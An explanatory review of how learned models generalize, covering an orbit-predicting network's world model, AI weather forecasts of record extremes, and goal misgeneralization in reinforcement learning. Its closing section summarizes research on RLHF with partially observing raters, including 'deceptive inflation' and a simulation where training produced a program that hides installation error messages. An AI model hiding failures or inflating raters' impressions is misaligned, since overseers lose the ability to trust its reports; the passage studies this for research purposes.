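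### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, since nearby places then have nearby values. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to errors that build up when a network predicts many steps from its own output. These errors often sent the simulated planets into the sun or off into space. To address this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. With a moderate amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates did better than the best networks that used bins, whatever the size of the training set. Without noise, they could do worse when the training set was large, as in the original study.

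The network predicted orbits accurately without representing the gravitational force precisely. With 100 past positions available, linear probes recovered the ellipse's length, width and orientation from the network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian world model.

They then limited the network to the two most recent positions. Newton's law needs no more than that, because over a short time step Δt

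next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration bends it toward the sun. The R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. So the architecture determined which description was easiest to read from the network.

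This improvement came with less accurate predictions of distant future positions. The networks with longer contexts predicted these better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so Kepler's method was the better solution to the training task.

*From Kepler to Newton* claims in its conference abstract that a correct world model is "impossible to learn" without such inductive biases. The evidence is more limited, because the long-context network already had most of the information about the force in readable form. The experiments also relied on linear probes and did not edit the representations to check whether the network used the force. All the simulated orbits had the same value of GM and a sun fixed at the origin, so the "force" in these experiments was the planet's acceleration, which depends only on its position.

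### Reading the force without retraining

A second reply blames fine-tuning. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
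| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Retraining the whole network mostly changed its deeper layers. Afterward, individual neurons in those layers carried less information about speed and distance, but just as much about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the mass of the sun, whereas the stars in the original training data varied in mass.

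That explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the test that produced the five formulas, in which Vafa and colleagues used stars of varying mass. The comparison also somewhat favors the linear probe. Internò and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the same 50 test sets, and the probe seems to have learned from a broader sample of orbits than the retrained network did.

The formulas found for the frozen network did not cleanly recover Newton's law. The best one was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term built from sines. A simpler candidate, 1 / (1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance. The frozen network evidently contains much information about the force, but these formulas are poor evidence that it contains the law.

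The two groups also measure different things. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what a network does when someone adapts it to a new task, which is how people often use large pretrained models. If fine-tuning erases the useful information, the network fails that test even though it had the information beforehand.

### Do the orbits determine the force?

A more basic problem with asking for the force is that it depends on the planet's mass, while the orbit practically doesn't. Dividing Newton's formula by the planet's mass, m, gives its acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't include m. If the Earth were a hundred times lighter, it would follow practically the same path, but the force on it would be a hundred times weaker.

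A planet's motion relative to its star depends on the sum of their masses, M + m. The time interval and the size of the orbit are enough to calculate this sum, but not to separate m from M. In the simulated data the planet adds at most 0.2% to the sum, so the sum is effectively the star's mass. But the planets' masses differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so the forces on two planets with the same orbit can differ by as much.

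The missing information could come from the sun, because a planet pulls its star around their common center of mass. The star's distance from that center is r × m / (M + m), so a recorded wobble would reveal the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues write that they recorded the sun's position too. But each bin is 0.014 AU wide, which hides nearly all of the wobble:

| Planet | Distance of star from center of mass | In bins |
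|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.000003 AU | 0.0002 |
| Jupiter | 0.005 AU | 0.35 |
| Typical planet in the simulations | 0.00008 AU | 0.005 |
| Heaviest and most distant planet, lightest star | 0.08 AU | 6 |

The simulated sun may not have moved at all. The researchers call its movements negligible, and their sample prompt places it at the origin. They also left out the pull of the planets on each other, which would have been another clue to the planets' masses. The main dataset therefore cannot teach a network the mass of a typical planet, so mass is a missing variable in the sense used in the first section. This is also an extreme case of the Othello result, because two systems that differ only in a planet's mass have the same next positions, and training rewards the network for treating them alike.

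The oracle received the masses, so its success does not show that the force can be calculated from the orbits alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. One known force and its distance are enough to calculate GmM for that system. But the network receives only positions when it makes a prediction, so it would have to store GmM for each of 1,000 test orbits and identify which orbit the positions belong to.

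The missing masses do not fully explain the formulas. A network that understood gravity but didn't know the planets' masses could assume an average mass and predict a force proportional to M/r², but none of the five formulas has that form. The wide range of forces may also have contributed. In the simulations, the force on a heavy, close planet can be about two billion times the force on a light, distant one, so a few very large forces dominate the squared error and the rest hardly affect training.

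The solar system test avoids this problem because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. This scaling removes both masses and leaves only the direction and the relative distance. The orbits contain all of this information, but the network still failed the test.

They also tried a dataset in which the masses should be recoverable, made up of pairs of bodies with similar masses, both moving around their center of mass. The ratio of their distances from the center gives the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the sum. The network did no better, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m / e^r. The masses may be hard to extract even from this data, because the bodies had at most a hundredth of the sun's mass and the orbits were apparently as wide as before, so the bodies moved slowly. For a typical pair recorded weekly, 500 time steps cover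 about 1% of an orbit, and each body's path bends away from a straight line by only one or two bins. Sequences recorded every six months are long enough to show a clear curve.

### Data, architecture or test

The five nonsensical formulas are mainly a product of the test. It required the network to predict a quantity that its input did not determine, trained it on forces of wildly different sizes, and then fitted formulas to the result. The failure on our solar system most likely came from retraining the whole network on a few labeled points from eight orbits, since a linear probe on a frozen copy could recover much of the force. Missing masses cannot explain that failure.

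That reading was only approximate because of the architecture. The bins distorted the map, and the long context made an ellipse more useful for prediction than a force. Training on more orbits of the same kind would not have changed this, because Kepler's description predicts them as well as the law of gravity does.

A fairer experiment would have the networks predict acceleration, which can be determined from the positions, and would compare a frozen network with a fine-tuned one on equally varied orbits. It could also include cases where the orbits are not ellipses, such as three bodies of similar mass. Predicting those orbits would require something closer to Newton's law.

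## Weather forecasts of extremes missing from the record

The orbit network could learn from millions of simulated solar systems, but an AI weather model has only one history of the atmosphere to learn from. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how each part will change. An AI weather model learns these changes from past weather. It takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. To forecast several days ahead, it repeats this step, using each prediction as the next input.

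Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced it by running a physics-based model over recent decades and correcting it with observations as it ran. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models generally also depend on physics-based systems for their starting conditions.

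Many AI weather models were trained on data from 1979 to 2017. An event that strikes a place once in 150 years on average has only about a 23% chance of appearing in 39 years of data for that place. Events that do appear have little effect on the average error. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. AI models now match or beat the best physics-based models on average, but their average accuracy is little evidence of how well they forecast the worst storms.

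Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but missing from the record. Weighting cannot help with a range the data never cover, so a network can forecast a gray swan only by generalizing from other events.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by removing storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They measured a storm's strength by the pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. In the tropics, pressures below 988 hPa correspond roughly to Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5. They trained five networks on each of five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015, then tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023.

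| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, none with a strong tropical storm | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| All with a strong tropical storm (also about 25%) | Far too weak |
| Those with a strong storm in the Western Pacific | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Those with a strong storm in the North Atlantic | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

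Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. Sun and colleagues used each network to forecast Lee from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Nearly all forecasts by the networks in the first two rows reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. In every forecast by the networks trained without strong tropical storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. People relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

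The same networks forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

Because removing a random quarter of the data did no harm, the missing storms must have caused the failure. However, the experiment used only one AI model, and the gap was wide, since the training storms stopped at Category 2 and the test storms began at Category 5. The networks predicted pressures about 8 hPa below the lowest tropical pressure in their training data, but the test required at least 18 hPa below. A model might therefore correctly forecast an event slightly more extreme than any in its training data and still fail this test.

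Training on strong storms in one ocean basin helped networks forecast strong storms in another. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms tested there would intensify, and on 3 of them they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. They did worse on the other 10, perhaps because their training data contained fewer strong storms overall.

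Training on storms outside the tropics didn't help the networks forecast extreme tropical cyclones, although many of those storms had equally low pressure. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapor and have their strongest winds near the center. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, and low pressure there often comes with weak wind. The networks therefore needed training examples of equally low pressure in tropical cyclones.

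Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind speed V at distance r from the center of a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, which balances the outward effects of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation. ERA5's cyclones satisfy the equation, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the center. Since this was true of the networks trained on all storms too, the violation alone can't explain why the others failed.

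### Dubai's rain and similar storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the city's airport received 144 mm of rain, a year and a half's worth. ERA5 shows an average of 60 mm in 12 hours over a 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that square in 1979–2020, a period that covers the training data of three leading AI models, was 33 mm.

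Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined the three models' forecasts in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. The third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

The study distinguishes two ways to forecast a locally unprecedented event. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker events in the same place. In translocation, it learns from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind in other places. A regional gray swan is unprecedented only locally, so a model may be able to forecast it by translocation. Only a global gray swan, which is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data, requires the extrapolation that FourCastNet could not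 do.

Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan. The researchers searched ERA5 between 20 and 50 degrees north for storms with the same structure, excluding tropical cyclones. They found many with at least as much rain. The humidity and the wind over Dubai were each within the local range, but their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new there.

The evidence that the models learned from those other storms is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computation, so the researchers fine-tuned on altered data and measured which parts of the input affect the predicted rain in Dubai. They found no evidence of extrapolation and concluded that the results point to translocation. The input measurements can show that a model responds to weather patterns in the wider region,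 but not where it learned the response. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm accurately, so the case doesn't show an advantage for AI.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

A few famous storms can't show how AI models handle unprecedented weather in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected record-breaking events from all over the world in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each ERA5 grid cell s, about 28 km wide at the equator, and each calendar month m, the heat record is

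r(s, m) = the highest temperature in cell s during month m in 1979–2017.

Any later temperature above r(s, m) counts as a heat record. Cold records use the lowest temperature, and wind records use the highest wind speed. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heat wave can produce thousands of records.

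Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest error for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

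The AI models mostly predicted heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit near its old record. HRES's errors grew less with the margin, and hardly at all for cold records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

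### Why the best average forecast is a mild one

Many AI models would predict muted extremes even if they had seen plenty of them, because training minimizes their squared error. Suppose the weather today leaves two possibilities for a city three days from now: a 10% chance of 45°C and a 90% chance of 35°C. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

0.1 × (45 − f)² + 0.9 × (35 − f)²,

which is smallest at the average, f = 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 35 = 36°C. That temperature will not occur, and the forecast gives no hint of the 10% chance of dangerous heat.

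More data on heat waves would not change this forecast, since 36°C is the correct average. A model that cannot represent conditions missing from its training data makes a different mistake. If that data never reached 45°C, the model might give such heat no probability and predict 35°C. The two problems are hard to tell apart from a single predicted temperature, but predicted probabilities would distinguish them, because the averaging model would give 45°C a 10% chance and the other model would give it 0%.

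Averaging can't explain the main result for FourCastNet. The networks trained with and without strong cyclones had the same training objective, so any muting from the objective would affect both.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging explains much of what Zhang and colleagues found. The three AI models predict an average, while HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme. The table below compares these two kinds of forecast in the example. The second forecaster picks one of the two temperatures at random, with the correct odds.

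| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, 45°C days | Average error, 45°C days | Share of forecasts at 45°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 36°C | 9 | 81 | −9°C | 0% |
| One possibility at random | 18 | 90 | −9°C | 10% |
| Always 45°C | 90 | 0 | 0°C | 100% |

Testing only on days that turned out extreme can be misleading because, as the last row shows, a useless forecaster who always predicts extreme heat gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared the models on cases where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

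Averaging explains why the AI models predict too few records, but it can't by itself explain why their errors on record-breaking days are larger than those of HRES. In the table, the average forecast has the same average error on hot days as the random one, and a smaller squared error. The squared error is smaller in general, because for any outcome y the expected squared error of a randomly chosen possibility is (average − y)² plus the variance of the possibilities. If HRES were one random possibility, based on the same information that the AI models had, it would have done worse than they did on the records. HRES must have had better information about those days or been biased toward heat when a record was possible.

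Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest the same. They compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts started from slightly different conditions. On heat records, HRES was warmer than that average in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error. A random member of the ensemble would be warmer than the average only about half the time. HRES ran at a higher resolution than the ensemble at the time, which may partly explain this. The comparison still weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. The ensemble isn't trained on past weather, yet its average also had larger errors than HRES on records, so doing worse than HRES is not enough to show that a model fails to extrapolate.

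### Scoring the probabilities

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two probabilistic AI models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, which each produce an ensemble of dozens of possible forecasts. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if not. In the example, a correct forecast of 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09, and the model that assigns 45°C a probability of zero has 0.10. The average includes all days, so a forecaster gains nothing by always predicting extremes.

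The next table gives results for heat records on land in 2022. The Brier scores and ratios are for forecasts three days ahead, while the missed records are for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. A record counts as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. The last column is the ratio of records that occurred to records forecast, so a value above 1 means the ensemble predicted too few.

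| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF | Records missed | Observed / forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The statistical correction, based on past forecasts, adjusts the ensemble's average and widens its narrow range. It missed as few records as the AI models, but it predicted too many. *Beyond the record* (2026), another evaluation of probabilistic forecasts, also disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

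The result depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as true. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, the state from which each HRES forecast starts, which has a resolution of 9 km compared with 31 km for ERA5. For 2022, the operational analysis contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, the two AI models lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the ensemble in 2020 when measured against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

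The AI models had evidently learned the peculiarities of their data along with the weather. Thermometer readings provide a more independent check, although both reconstructions also use them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast missed 50–52% of the station records, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. The AI models' advantage therefore seems real for heat in 2022, but smaller than the first comparison suggests. The study examines only 2022 in detail and covers only heat extremes.

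### Were the records outside the training data?

A monthly record at one place is a weak form of novelty. Even in an unchanging climate, a given month in the 40th year of observations has a 1 in 40 chance of setting a new record. A heat record for January may also be an ordinary temperature for April in the same place, or for January a few hundred kilometers to the south. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes the general point that an event can be unprecedented at its location but not in a global training set.

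Zhang and colleagues call their definition of extrapolation strong because it requires at least one variable to lie beyond its earlier range. That range covers one place and month, but the network learns from all places and months together. In the terms of the Dubai study, every record they tested could be a regional gray swan. Neither they nor Wessel and colleagues report how many of the records were global gray swans. Counting them would be difficult, because a similar temperature elsewhere helps the network only if similar weather produced it.

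Some of the records were already in a model's training data. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so it may have seen temperatures above the 1979–2017 record. Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. This version was still less accurate than HRES on the records in 2020, the test year, and missing training data can't explain that because its fine-tuning data included 2020. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which were trained only on data up to 2017, showed the same pattern. Unseen conditions may have contributed to their errors, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

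The success of the probabilistic models calls for similar caution. Google fine-tuned both on recent ECMWF analyses, so heat above the 1979–2017 record may not have been new to them either. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. But they show that any such limits didn't make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble, which is the more useful finding for a weather service choosing between the two. Sun and colleagues removed storms from the training data, which gives better evidence of what a network can infer about events it wasn't trained on, but so far only for one model and one kind of event.

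### Better storm tracks, weak winds

Chalumeau and colleagues compared probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least Category 1, choosing storms from years after each model's training data. They scored the predicted location by how densely an ensemble's forecasts clustered around the storm's actual position.

For 2021–2023, GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% of the storms that could be scored, and FourCastNet 3 beat the ensemble on 58%. For 2025, the operational GenCast beat the ensemble on 78%, and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did so on about 90%. The 2025 figures cover 41 of 53 storms because the method requires enough forecasts in which the storm can be identified.

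In 2025, the AI models FGN and GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak compared with the operational analysis, whereas the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. But stronger winds went with lower pressure in the AI forecasts almost as consistently as in the analysis. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analysis.

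ERA5 contains many cyclones of Category 1 and above, so this does not test extrapolation. Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence of how well a model predicts intensities missing from its training data. FourCastNet predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms well even when trained without strong storms, because the surrounding winds that steer a storm are not unusual.

The AI models' winds may be too weak because the winds in their training data are too weak. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the models' storms remained close to ERA5's in strength even after fine-tuning on the sharper operational analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model that was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size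 were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts with lead times at least a day shorter. The model still used coarse atmospheric data as input, so those data must contain more information about a storm's strength than ERA5's wind speeds suggest.

### Supplying the missing extremes

When a better record of past events is not enough, researchers can generate events that have not happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and slightly adjust the initial weather until a weather model produces a more severe storm. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which went north over the Atlantic, so that it turned west toward the American coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell to more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Networks could train on such storms, but they would also learn any errors in the weather model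 that produced them.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network can generate storms beyond its training data. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, then had the model continue each withheld storm from its first hours of rain. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. The task was easier than FourCastNet's, whose result this seems to contradict. The researchers asked the model for an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to find out whether the storm will become extreme.

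Planners also need generated weather to occur with the right frequency. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) checked this in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, using PlaSim, a simplified climate model fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. They trained an AI model on 100 simulated years and used it to generate 50,000 summers. The generated summers had the wrong frequency of heat waves of a given strength, even heat waves that PlaSim produces every few decades.

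The AI model was still useful for choosing which simulations to continue. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and regularly paused them. The AI model forecast which were heading toward a heat wave, and the program copied those and dropped others, keeping track of the probabilities. Because PlaSim did all the simulating, the AI model's errors affected the efficiency but did not bias the result. The estimates were accurate for PlaSim's climate, even for heat waves expected once in tens of thousands of years, and took roughly a hundredth of the usual computation. The study did not test how well PlaSim's rarest heat waves match those of the real atmosphere.

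## Goals and rewards inferred from incomplete evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, whereas the weather models learned to predict. The network's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the system that follows the rule is an agent. The training situations are again only a sample, and pursuing either of two different goals may earn the same reward in all of them. The reward can also be based on incomplete evidence, because developers often fit it to the judgments of people who saw only part of what happened.

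### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game that tests how well agents handle unseen levels. The agent starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a single coin at the far right. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level therefore earn the same reward in every level, so testing agents on new levels made in the same way cannot distinguish the two goals.

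In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the end, then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged enemies and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. An agent that died or got stuck would show a failure of capability instead.

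An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence on them.

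"Go to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the final wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. Agents that reached it kept going right in all 114 trials. However, the training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on these estimates. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin.

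When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of those levels, it misses the reward in only about 0.9% of all training levels. In Waterbirds, exceptions made up a larger share of the training data, but models still learned the shortcut, perhaps because 240 images are easier to memorize than 2,000 levels (2% of 100,000).

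Varying the coin's position over part of the level can be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, they had to let the cheese appear over quite a large area before the agents stopped using location as a cue.

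In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data were consistent with either color or shape as the goal, so the agent's choice depended on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, much as the networks in the Waterbirds section preferred simple features.

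### Choosing levels that separate the goals

Developers may not know which two goals their levels fail to distinguish. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a way to automatically find levels that tell the goals apart.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 95% of later mazes, the mouse will average 0.05. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of training levels (here, mazes) that distinguish the two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.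 They do not show that it will happen, since that depends on inductive bias.

Their remedy is to minimize the largest regret. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

minimize over policies π: max over levels θ of [best return in θ − return of π in θ],

where the return is the total reward. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01 in training, but a regret of 1 in every maze with the cheese elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and trains the mouse on those. Since one policy can be optimal in every maze, a policy within 0.01 of the best possible score on this objective falls short by at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels. Group DRO has a similar aim, but it needs someone to label the groups.

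An adversary that looks for low returns might keep choosing mazes where the cheese is unreachable, because every mouse gets a return of 0 in them, but the mouse learns nothing from these mazes. Choosing mazes by high regret avoids this, because a maze that no mouse can solve has zero regret.

In experiments on small grid worlds, training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can create levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption is doubtful when the reward comes from human judgment.

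### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also uses, is

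P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score of an answer to a given question. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people choose y₁ over y₂ 73% of the time, its score should be about 1 point higher. The comparisons determine only differences between scores, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best. If raters see everything and choose according to this formula, unlimited comparisons are enough to find the best policy.

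Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what happens when raters see only part of the events. Let s be everything that happened, O(s) the part the rater sees, and G(s) the true return. The rater has a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what might have produced the visible part, and judges by the expected return. A standard reward model, which assumes that the rater saw everything, then learns

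G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all courses of events s′.

Suppose there are three outcomes, two of which, A and B, look identical to the rater. When either occurs, a trusting rater thinks there is an 80% chance that it is A, and a suspicious rater thinks there is a 30% chance.

| Outcome | True return | Learned from trusting rater | Learned from suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
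| A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A developer must choose between a risky policy, which leads to A 30% of the time and to B otherwise, and a safe policy, which always leads to C. The true average returns are 3 for the risky policy and 6 for the safe one. But under the reward learned from the trusting rater, the average returns are 8 for the risky policy and 6 for the safe one, so the learned reward ranks the worse policy higher.

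Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if the rater overestimates its return by more on average and its learned return is also higher. The average overestimate is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for the risky policy and 0 for the safe one. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

Now suppose a reliable policy that always leads to A replaces the risky one. Its true return is 10, but the reward learned from the suspicious rater gives it 3 and the safe policy 6. Choosing the safe policy reduces the underestimate from 7 to 0 but lowers the true return by 4 points. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but has a lower true return than the reference policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan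 the next steps.

No fixed level of belief in A works for both choices, because the first requires a belief below 60% and the second a belief above 60%. A rater who knew how each policy behaves would use 30% for the risky policy and 100% for the reliable one, and would judge both correctly. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that a perfect reasoner who knows the policy will judge it correctly, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

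They also prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways this kind of training can go wrong, provided that the events fully determine what the rater sees. For any policy,

learned return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If training selects a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy has a lower true return but at least as high a learned return. Its learned return minus its true return is therefore larger than the best policy's, so its overestimate must be higher, its underestimate lower, or both.

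In one of the paper's simulations, a program installs software and can suppress error messages. The installation succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks a missing message is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. By the paper's formulas, the true return is 3.5 for showing errors and 3.0 for hiding them, but the learned returns are 3.5 and 4.5. Training in the simulation produced a program that hides errors.

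### Modeling what the rater saw

A developer who knows what the raters saw and believed can fit the reward to those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy. The corrected method produced the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

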